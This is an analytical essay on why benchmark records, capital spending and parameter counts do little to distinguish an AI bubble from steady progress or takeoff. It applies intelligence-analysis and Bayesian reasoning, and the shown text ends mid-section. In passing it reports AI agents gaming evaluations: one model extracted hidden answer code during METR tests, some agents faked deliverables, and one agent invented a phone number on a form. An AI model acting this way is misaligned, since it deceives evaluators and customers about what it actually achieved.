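# Popular AI progress indicators with little diagnostic value: benchmark gains, capital expenditure, parameter counts and funding rounds

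## Three scenarios and what makes an indicator diagnostic

Public discussion of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on four kinds of number. A benchmark record is a new top score on a standard test for AI systems. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly data centres and chips. A parameter count is the number of internal values that training adjusts in an AI model, and it measures the model's size. A funding round raises new money from investors and sets a valuation, the price of the whole company.

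Journalists, investors and officials treat these numbers as indicators, meaning observable signs of which future is unfolding. But people with opposite expectations can cite the same number. A record year of data-centre construction fits the view that investors are acting irrationally, the view that AI is improving steadily, and the view that AI is about to start improving itself. To tell whether an indicator helps to choose between such views, one has to define them and then ask how probable the indicator would be under each.

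### The scenarios

In the bubble scenario, AI investment and valuations exceed what later returns justify and fall sharply within a few years, however useful the technology is. In the steady-progress scenario, AI capabilities and use keep growing at roughly their recent rates, and the technology spreads gradually through the economy. In the takeoff scenario, AI automates enough AI research within a few years that progress speeds itself up, as each generation of systems does more of the work of building the next.

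Official scenario exercises divide up the future somewhat differently. The most widely circulated set is the four paths described in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, includes all four.

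| OECD scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue | Nearest of the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Fast at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and in need of much human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 | None |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly scoped tasks | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" | None |
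| Progress continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks in digital environments | Moore's law | Steady progress |
| Progress accelerates | Equal or superior to humans at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 | Takeoff, in part |

Takeoff only partly matches the last row, because the OECD defines that row by the ability systems reach by 2030. In the OECD's scenario, systems reach that level through a combination of more computing power, algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI coding assistants. Takeoff, as defined above, refers specifically to the feedback from AI into AI research. If systems reached human level through scale alone while human researchers remained the bottleneck, that would meet the OECD's definition but not the definition of takeoff.

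The bubble scenario has no row because the OECD sorts futures by what AI can do and treats money only as an input. A large drop in investment is one of several ways progress might stall, and disappointing returns are one reason it might slow. Hobbs and colleagues also note that a lag in productivity gains could weaken investment. A crash and a slowdown in the technology can therefore each cause the other, but they are different things.

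The OECD exercise attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, and the experts it consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. Its evidence stops at October 2025, and the bottom of its range is already out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 AI systems could complete, with a 50 percent success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person up to about 2.5 hours. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites about 12 hours for February 2026, but cautions that a measure of software tasks at partial reliability does not carry over to other work. Even the slowest path in the British exercise ends with systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. "Steady" progress therefore means only that progress does not speed itself up, and continuing at recent rates is still fast by the standards of most technologies.

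### Prices and capabilities

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, said in a Bloomberg interview that he was "more worried about the financial valuation bubble than" a technological one. Gizmodo excerpted the interview in *The Most Worrying Bits from Bloomberg's Worrisome AI Bubble Q&A*. In his view, high valuations require both that the technology work very well and that its makers profit from it.

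The valuations fall if the technology disappoints, but also if it works and the profits do not materialize. Furman gives the example of computer chips. A processor that runs twice as fast does not let its owner write documents or answer emails twice as fast, so much of the added speed goes unused. AI could likewise stay on its technical trends and still produce improvements that customers will not pay much for. Proof that the technology works therefore removes only the first threat to the valuations.

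The economist Jared Bernstein made the same distinction in a radio interview, KAXE's *Is the AI boom an AI bubble?* (2025). He asked whether the returns justify the level of financing, without disparaging what AI might do for the economy. His precedent was nineteenth-century railways, which transformed the economies that built them even though investors overpaid and the bubble caused havoc when it burst. In Tech Policy Press' *What are the implications if the AI boom turns to bust?*, a co-author of Bernstein's granted that the revenue is real and that AI speeds up his own coding. He still thought a bubble much more likely than not, because those gains have to be measured against what the market has already priced in.

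The same path of capability can therefore be a bubble at one price and a bargain at another. This also explains why some writers treat the two questions as one. A scenario-planning essay by the technology publisher O'Reilly contrasts an "economic singularity", close to takeoff, with AI as a "normal technology" that takes decades to spread, and concludes that if AI is normal, trillion-dollar valuations are symptoms of a bubble. The inference works if investors have priced in something like takeoff, because steady progress would then be enough to ruin them. But that premise is about investors' expectations and has to be established separately from any claim about the technology. The same essay also lists signs of a "normal technology" recovering after a bubble, which fits the railway pattern rather well.

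The Government Office for Science describes two such cases in its slow-progress scenarios, both of which include a market correction in 2028. In Slow Burn, credit contracts and many start-ups collapse, yet by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and the market has mostly recovered. In Open Frontier, the correction happens because businesses switch to cheaper models that anyone can run, which lowers the valuations of the leading developers but doesn't hurt customers and may benefit them.

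Takeoff could also coincide with a bubble, though this combination sounds odder, since a technology that improves itself ought to be very valuable. Today's shareholders might not capture that value, because competition could pass the gains to customers or a late entrant could overtake the companies that paid for the early data centres.

The bubble scenario, as defined, overlaps with the other two, but scenarios must not overlap if their probabilities are to add up to one. The overlap disappears if every future with a sharp fall in valuations counts as a bubble, and only futures without one count as steady progress or takeoff. Futures in which progress slows but valuations hold up then fall outside all three scenarios, so a complete calculation would need a fourth category for them.

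### Heuer's feverish patient

Intelligence analysts also have to choose between explanations that fit most of the facts. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), written for the CIA, illustrates the problem with a patient who has a fever. The fever is good evidence that the patient is ill, but it helps little in identifying the illness because so many illnesses cause fever.

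Evidence is diagnostic, in Heuer's sense, when it changes an analyst's judgement of the relative likelihood of competing hypotheses. Evidence consistent with all of them may have no diagnostic value. Its value also depends on the question being asked. A high temperature helps show that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heavy spending on data centres is likewise strong evidence against the idea that AI is a passing curiosity with no serious money behind it, which hardly anyone in the present debate believes.

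Heuer built a procedure around this point. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and items of evidence down the side, then works along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis. Heuer's sample table, with entries he invented, concerns whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation fits every hypothesis, since he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten and then do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad are diagnostic, since they are more likely if Iraq is preparing to retaliate.

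Most people start with the hypothesis they favour and collect evidence that agrees with it. Heuer observes that much of this evidence also agrees with rival hypotheses. Someone who expects takeoff can collect many accurate reports of benchmark records and giant funding rounds, but these may barely strengthen the case for takeoff over steady progress.

### Bayes' rule for three scenarios

Heuer suggests an optional refinement, which is to replace the pluses and minuses in the table with probabilities: how likely would this item of evidence be if this hypothesis were true? With those numbers in hand, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each scenario. Write E for the observation. For takeoff, the rule is:

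P(takeoff | E) = P(E | takeoff) × P(takeoff) ÷ P(E)

where

P(E) = P(E | bubble) × P(bubble) + P(E | steady) × P(steady) + P(E | takeoff) × P(takeoff)

P(takeoff) is the prior, the probability one gave to takeoff before the observation. P(E | takeoff) is the probability of the observation if takeoff is under way. The result, P(takeoff | E), is the posterior. The formulas for the other two scenarios have the same form and denominator.

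For any pair of scenarios, Zlotnick gives a shorter version, R = P × L, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, his account of trials he took part in as a CIA analyst. P is the odds of one hypothesis against another before the evidence, and R is the odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If foreign troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and a deployment doubles the odds of war. If L is 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged and has no diagnostic value, which increases the further L is from 1.

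Suppose the bubble, steady progress and takeoff scenarios each have a prior probability of one third. Suppose also that the probability of the large technology companies setting a new record for capital expenditure this quarter is 0.80 under the bubble scenario, 0.90 under steady progress and 0.98 under takeoff. For contrast, a second observation has probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 under the same three scenarios. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

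| | Bubble | Steady progress | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of record capex | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Posterior after record capex | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Probability of the contrasting sign | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Posterior after the contrasting sign | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

With equal priors, the probability of takeoff given the record is 0.98 divided by 2.68, the sum of the three capex probabilities. The record therefore raises the probability of takeoff from 33 percent to 37 percent, while the contrasting sign raises it to 80 percent.

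The figure for the bubble is as high as 0.80, even though the scenario ends in a crash, because a bubble looks like growth until it bursts. If the crash happens once and is equally likely in any quarter of the next three years, the chance that it comes in this particular quarter is one in twelve. Multiplying the 0.90 for steady progress by eleven twelfths gives about 0.83, which is close to 0.80.

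Record capex has a probability of 0.98 in the takeoff scenario and the contrasting sign only 0.60, but record capex is far weaker evidence for takeoff. The likelihood ratio of takeoff against the bubble is 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, for record capex and 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12, for the contrasting sign. An argument that a number points to takeoff has to show both that takeoff would produce it and that the rival scenarios probably would not.

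A sign's diagnostic value depends on which scenarios are being compared. The contrasting sign has a ratio of only 2 between steady progress and the bubble, so an investor worried about overpaying would learn much less from it than someone worried about self-improving AI.

The inputs can be criticized as made up. Zlotnick reports that critics inside the CIA raised this objection too, arguing that analysts would disagree about the exact figure for any item. Defenders of the Bayesian method replied that analysts disagree anyway, and that leaving the disagreement unspoken does not make it less serious. For the popular AI indicators, precision also hardly matters. If an observation has a probability of at least 0.80 under every scenario, the likelihood ratio between any two scenarios is at most 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25, which turns even odds into 56 percent against 44.

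The priors matter more, but they do not rescue the indicator. Someone who gives takeoff 10 percent, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, arrives at 11 percent after record capex and at 47 percent after the contrasting sign. (A quarter without a record would be a different observation with a different ratio.)

### Why the rivals share so many signs

Zlotnick describes a case that closely resembles the AI debate. A large power threatens a small neighbour, and reports arrive that its troops are moving towards the border. The reports should barely change an analyst's estimate of the chance of invasion, even though they look like strong evidence in hindsight. If the large power doesn't invade, it could either apply extreme pressure short of war or leave the neighbour alone. Weeks of threats, propaganda and military alerts have already made the second possibility very hard to believe.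 A government applying extreme pressure would also move troops to the border, so the reports are about as likely without an invasion as with one, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The range of sceptical views about AI has narrowed similarly. Rising investment and better test scores were strong evidence against the older view that little was happening. Sceptics now mostly claim that investors are overpaying for something real, but investors who overpay would also build data centres, finance start-ups and get improving products.

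*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, takes a more favourable view of capital investment. It counts investment among the inputs that carry real predictive signal, because it reflects informed bets by people with their own money at stake. The example above allows for some of this, since it makes record spending more likely under takeoff than under the bubble. But the signal would be strong only if investors spent at record rates mainly when takeoff was near, and they also do so in a bubble. The report also addresses a broader question, which is when AI able to do most economically valuable work will arrive. Investment may well help to distinguish an early date from a very late one while doing little to distinguish a boom that pays off from one that does not.

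Capital expenditure is hard to weigh as evidence because it drives AI progress as well as reflecting it. It pays for the computing power behind much of the improvement in AI, and Bengio and colleagues name uncertainty over continued investment as a major reason why capabilities in the coming years are hard to foresee. Zlotnick discusses this sort of evidence using President Kennedy's 1962 warnings against Soviet missiles in Cuba. A mechanical analyst would raise the odds of missiles because such warnings are more likely if missiles are on their way, even though Kennedy issued them to lower those odds. Zlotnick advises starting from even odds and judging directly where they should stand after the news. A single quarter of record spending should probably leave them about where they were, because the steady-progress and takeoff scenarios both assume heavy spending from the outset.

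### Uninformative is different from unimportant

An indicator with a likelihood ratio near 1 does little to distinguish the scenarios, but it can still matter for other questions. An economist forecasting next year's output needs the capital expenditure figure whichever scenario is true. In the interview that Gizmodo excerpted, Furman described the hundreds of billions of dollars a year going into data centres and energy as real activity, separate from the valuations, and as the only thing then driving the American economy.

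For a grid operator deciding where to put the next substation, a company's construction budget is close to an ideal indicator, because it shows how much load is coming and roughly when. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and a survey whose median forecast has AI using 7.4 percent of American electricity by the end of that year. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that data centres will account for a fifth of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies up to 2030.

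The same operator must also decide whether to sign a thirty-year contract. Power stations outlast the chips they supply, and a plant ordered for a data centre may need other customers after a crash. O'Reilly bets that the energy infrastructure will keep its value even if the chips do not. Whether the operator should rely on that bet depends on which scenario is unfolding, and a record quarter of capital expenditure is almost no help in telling which.

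## Headline benchmark gains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores can rise quickly. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The benchmark's makers then declared it saturated, meaning that top systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish them.

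A climb like this reflects a real gain in ability. But benchmark scores usually climb this way, and the pattern looks much the same whether AI is in a bubble, progressing steadily or heading for a takeoff.

### From launch to saturation

Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. They also prefer tasks that a program can grade, since marking thousands of answers by hand is expensive. Greg Burnham heads benchmarking at Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath. On an Epoch AI podcast, he suggested trying a task on an AI coding assistant before building a benchmark around it. If the task is useful and the assistant still fails after half a day of prompting, it could be made into a benchmark.

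Scores therefore start near zero and can do almost nothing but rise. Developers can also improve their models most easily on gradable tasks. Much current training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when each attempt can be graded quickly and automatically, as it can on a benchmark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a platform for training. Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, also leak into training data. A developer who buys practice tasks that resemble a benchmark breaks no rule, and the model may well get better at similar work outside the test.

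Heavy use of a benchmark exposes its mistakes. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software and runs tests on the fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That means at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that fixed every bug correctly could therefore score well below 100 percent, and a near-perfect score would be reason to suspect that the model had been trained on the expected answers. The audit found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data.

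The tests are also too lenient. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that the software's maintainers would reject most of the solutions that pass.

Flaws and saturation both lead to new versions of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is part of a revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and it has 43 problems, down from 50. The scores of 5 percent and 97.6 percent therefore come from different sets, though the errors explain little of the gap. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could score on them, 5 percent of the whole set would be only about 9 percent of the sound problems.

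Epoch AI has also built a harder successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from questions that mathematicians have not solved. Kapoor and colleagues count five well-known benchmarks that gained successors within two years, and forecasters who disagree about most other things expect today's tests to saturate too. Sometimes models have mastered many of a successor's early tasks before it comes out. This happened with MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the testing organisation METR and in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code.

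### Records in every scenario

Many benchmarks are in use at any one time, and they are at different stages of this cycle. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of setting a record on each of fifteen benchmarks, independently of the others. The chance of at least one record is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96 percent. If progress slows until the chance on each benchmark is 10 percent, the chance of at least one record is still 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent.

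In this example, halving the chance of success on every test gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The numbers are invented, and in practice a strong model tends to do well on many tests at once. If results were perfectly correlated, the ratio would be 2, which is still modest. Developers also choose which results to announce, which pushes the ratio back towards 1.

AI systems keep setting benchmark records both during steady progress and in a bubble that has not yet burst. Records would come faster during a takeoff, but a newspaper reader who already sees one every few weeks could not easily notice that the interval had shortened.

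Benchmark scores cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a series of models that improves at a steady pace produces an S-shaped curve. Scores rise slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top, and readers can easily mistake the steep middle for accelerating progress.

One example is ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as a test of whether AI agents, models that act by themselves over many steps, can adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. The best score was 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September. The rate of improvement more than tripled, from about 7 percentage points a month to about 24.

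Odds, the ratio of success to failure, are a better guide for a bounded score. They rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 and then to 1.68, which is roughly a tripling every month in both periods. On that scale there was no acceleration at all. (The calculation treats the score as a simple success rate, which is only approximately right, because ARC Prize also rewards solving a task in few actions.)

The score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra earned its 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. That run cost $26,000. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9 percent, as EconoTimes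 pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points, more than the gain from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score. In late October 2026, Google claimed first place on it with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the index's makers then rebuilt it so that developers cannot train on most of the test. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If the rebuild came between the two scores, the six-point difference could overstate or understate the real gain.

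The top score is low again on GDPx, a new benchmark of long tasks from eleven professional fields that the research firm SemiAnalysis launched on 2 November. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's Turkish-language report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks. If they also sell similar tasks to AI developers, GDPx scores should climb quickly, and the low starting point leaves room for many new records.

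### Construct validity

An accurately reported score on a well-made test can still mislead if the test measures something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure.

GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built specially for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* attributed the result to the mix of tasks. Astra struggled with tasks that required precise movement but excelled at those where general knowledge helped, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. With a couple more precision tasks, another model might have come first, so Astra's lead did not show that it was the best model for robotics overall.

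Low validity can also cause a benchmark to understate ability. An agent may fail a task on the web because a site requires proof that the user is human. Budgets also limit what benchmarks can test. Anthropic spent roughly $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, and evaluators cannot spend that much on each of hundreds of tasks. Average scores on cheap tasks therefore reveal little about what a system can do with a large budget and some help getting past incidental obstacles.

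Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue for open-world evaluations, which test a system on a long, messy, real task and rely on close reading of a few runs instead of automatic scoring. They set up a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the result. Apple approved the app ten days later. Humans intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent forgot where to find its login details. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

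A pass mark would have hidden much of what the researchers found in the logs. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form. It also reorganised its checking routine without prompting, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing.

One success proves that an agent can publish a simple app with a little help, but it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations are hard to reproduce and cannot rank models. The app experiment is a useful warning to Apple about a coming flood of submissions, but it is weak evidence about the scenarios because all of them are consistent with this result.

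The project's later experiments addressed the ability that takeoff depends on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credits for computing chips and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing that study. Because the original papers were not public, their answers can't have leaked into the training data, and the graders know the question better than almost anyone.

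Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's members. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. They began with reasonable ideas, tried them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer built into the setup rejected every draft, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, most of the same failures recurred, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over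 two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The researchers also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could change the verdict on a borderline paper, but the reviews were harsh enough that unbiased graders would probably have rejected these papers too.

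It is less clear what the failures imply about takeoff. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent had a 30 percent chance of passing such a test in mid-2026 if takeoff is coming within a few years, and a 5 percent chance under steady progress. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of takeoff. A failure would count only slightly against it, with a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, which turns even odds into 42 against 58. Kirgis and colleagues also allow that AI research might speed up without agents that can handle open-ended questions.

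### Broad indices and task lengths

Burnham thinks critics ask too much of benchmarks. A model that does well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, can answer similar questions, but he thinks nobody should have expected it to run a laboratory. He adds that coding agents became useful, including on tasks unlike the published tests. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less sure. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would handle GPQA questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than those that followed when models were answering half of them. Both still think benchmarks are worth having, and the better argument for them relies on measures that combine many tasks.

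The Epoch Capabilities Index places models and benchmarks on a common scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting this formula to many models and benchmarks together gives every model a value of C. The scale can continue after old benchmarks saturate, as long as some models have been tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones. It also corrects for the steep middle of the curve, which makes progress on single benchmarks appear to accelerate.

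GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calculates that the top score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the rate was about 16 points a year. Progress on the index sped up once, around the time of the first models trained to reason at length, and then continued at an almost constant pace. However, if all the component tests favour work that a program can check, the combined score does too, so the index does not solve the problem of construct validity.

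METR measures ability in human working time. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The model may complete the same tasks much faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

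If progress is steady, METR's time horizon should double at regular intervals, which forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In a takeoff, the intervals should shrink as AI does more of the research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months.

If the first doubling takes 120 days and, in a takeoff, each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the first three doublings take 120 + 108 + 97 = 325 days, compared with 360 under steady progress. Six doublings take 562 days instead of 720. Such a takeoff would eventually be unmistakable, because all doublings after the sixth would fit into less than two years. After the first year, however, the two paths are only 35 days apart, so telling them apart early requires precise measurements.

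METR's measurements have become less precise. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such attempts. Counting them as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes.

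The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The range is wide because few tasks in the set are long enough to challenge the model, so how a handful of them are scored can shift the whole curve. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with this task set. A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but beyond the longest tasks in the set the curve is mostly extrapolation.

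METR has since relied on more varied evidence. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

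### Acceleration on a fixed scale

A lasting increase in the rate of improvement on an unchanged scale would be good evidence for takeoff over steady progress. The strongest report of such an increase so far concerns Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

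The finding has serious caveats, most of which METR raised itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The blogger thezvi finds the conclusion convincing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that the released models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The data points that rule this out come from models the public cannot test.

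The Epoch index's rate of growth also nearly doubled in 2024, then held steady for about two years. Steady progress can therefore include a single doubling of the rate, perhaps whenever developers find a better training method. Takeoff would require the rate to keep rising. A second and third increase on the same scale, each coming sooner than the last, would be very hard to explain as steady progress.

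Few scales stay fixed for long. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further as an assistant, and perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts each next piece of text. Measuring it on the same unseen text each time would allow comparisons over several years without new tasks. However, it would be only an indirect measure of how well a model does useful work, and a developer would have to keep the text out of the training data.

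### From scored tasks to paid work

Accelerating benchmark gains do little to help detect a bubble, because a bubble depends on whether the returns justify the price. To judge that, it is useful to compare progress on scored tasks with progress on work that someone would pay for.

The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring paid work directly. Its tasks are real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, and human graders decide whether the customer would probably have accepted the AI's version. The best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time in autumn 2025 and about a fifth of the time a year later, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. An eightfold gain on real jobs is much better evidence of useful progress than a record on a puzzle benchmark. But some agents took shortcuts, such as using an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, and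 a customer who has to check every delivery to find the fifth that is acceptable may save little time.

An AI agent can have a high average score and still be unreliable. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday office and household tasks from November 2026, runs each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded on all three runs in fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. An employer deciding whether to give a job to an agent will probably care more about how often it succeeds on every run than about its average score.

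Data from inside companies point to slower progress than the benchmarks do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. The tasks that AI can complete in real work are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The length of tasks completed at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. However, four months is a short period, and employees may give better agents harder and vaguer jobs, in which case the measured task length will understate the gain.

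An agent that can do a task may still not help the person who uses it. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer with AI tools than without them, contrary to expectations. The trial dates from 2025 and its tools are now old, but newer tools can also be capable without making workers faster.

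Reading the two trends together separates the scenarios better than either one alone.

| Progress on a fixed scale | Progress on paid work | Scenario that gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Rate keeps rising | Rate keeps rising | Takeoff |
| Rate keeps rising | Little change | Bubble, if prices assume rapid returns; takeoff remains possible |
| Rate roughly constant | Steady gains | Steady progress, unless prices assume more |
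| Rate roughly constant | Little change | Bubble |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. Companies need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, so changes in paid work would lag behind the scores even if a takeoff had begun. A developer can use a better model in its own research long before an insurer or a law firm has finished testing it, so AI research would be among the first kinds of real work to change in a takeoff. Little change there would be much stronger evidence against a takeoff than slow adoption by insurers.

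## Parameter counts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses its parameters to calculate which token is likely to come next. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to make the correct token more probable. Extra parameters let a model store more facts and represent finer patterns, but also make it more expensive to run.

The parameter count became a popular measure of progress because for a few years it tracked capability. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, ten times more than any earlier model that used all its parameters at once, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. GPT-3 could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) includes a chart in which average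 accuracy on 42 benchmarks rises with model size. One participant in a workshop on GPT-3 said that the growth of capability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

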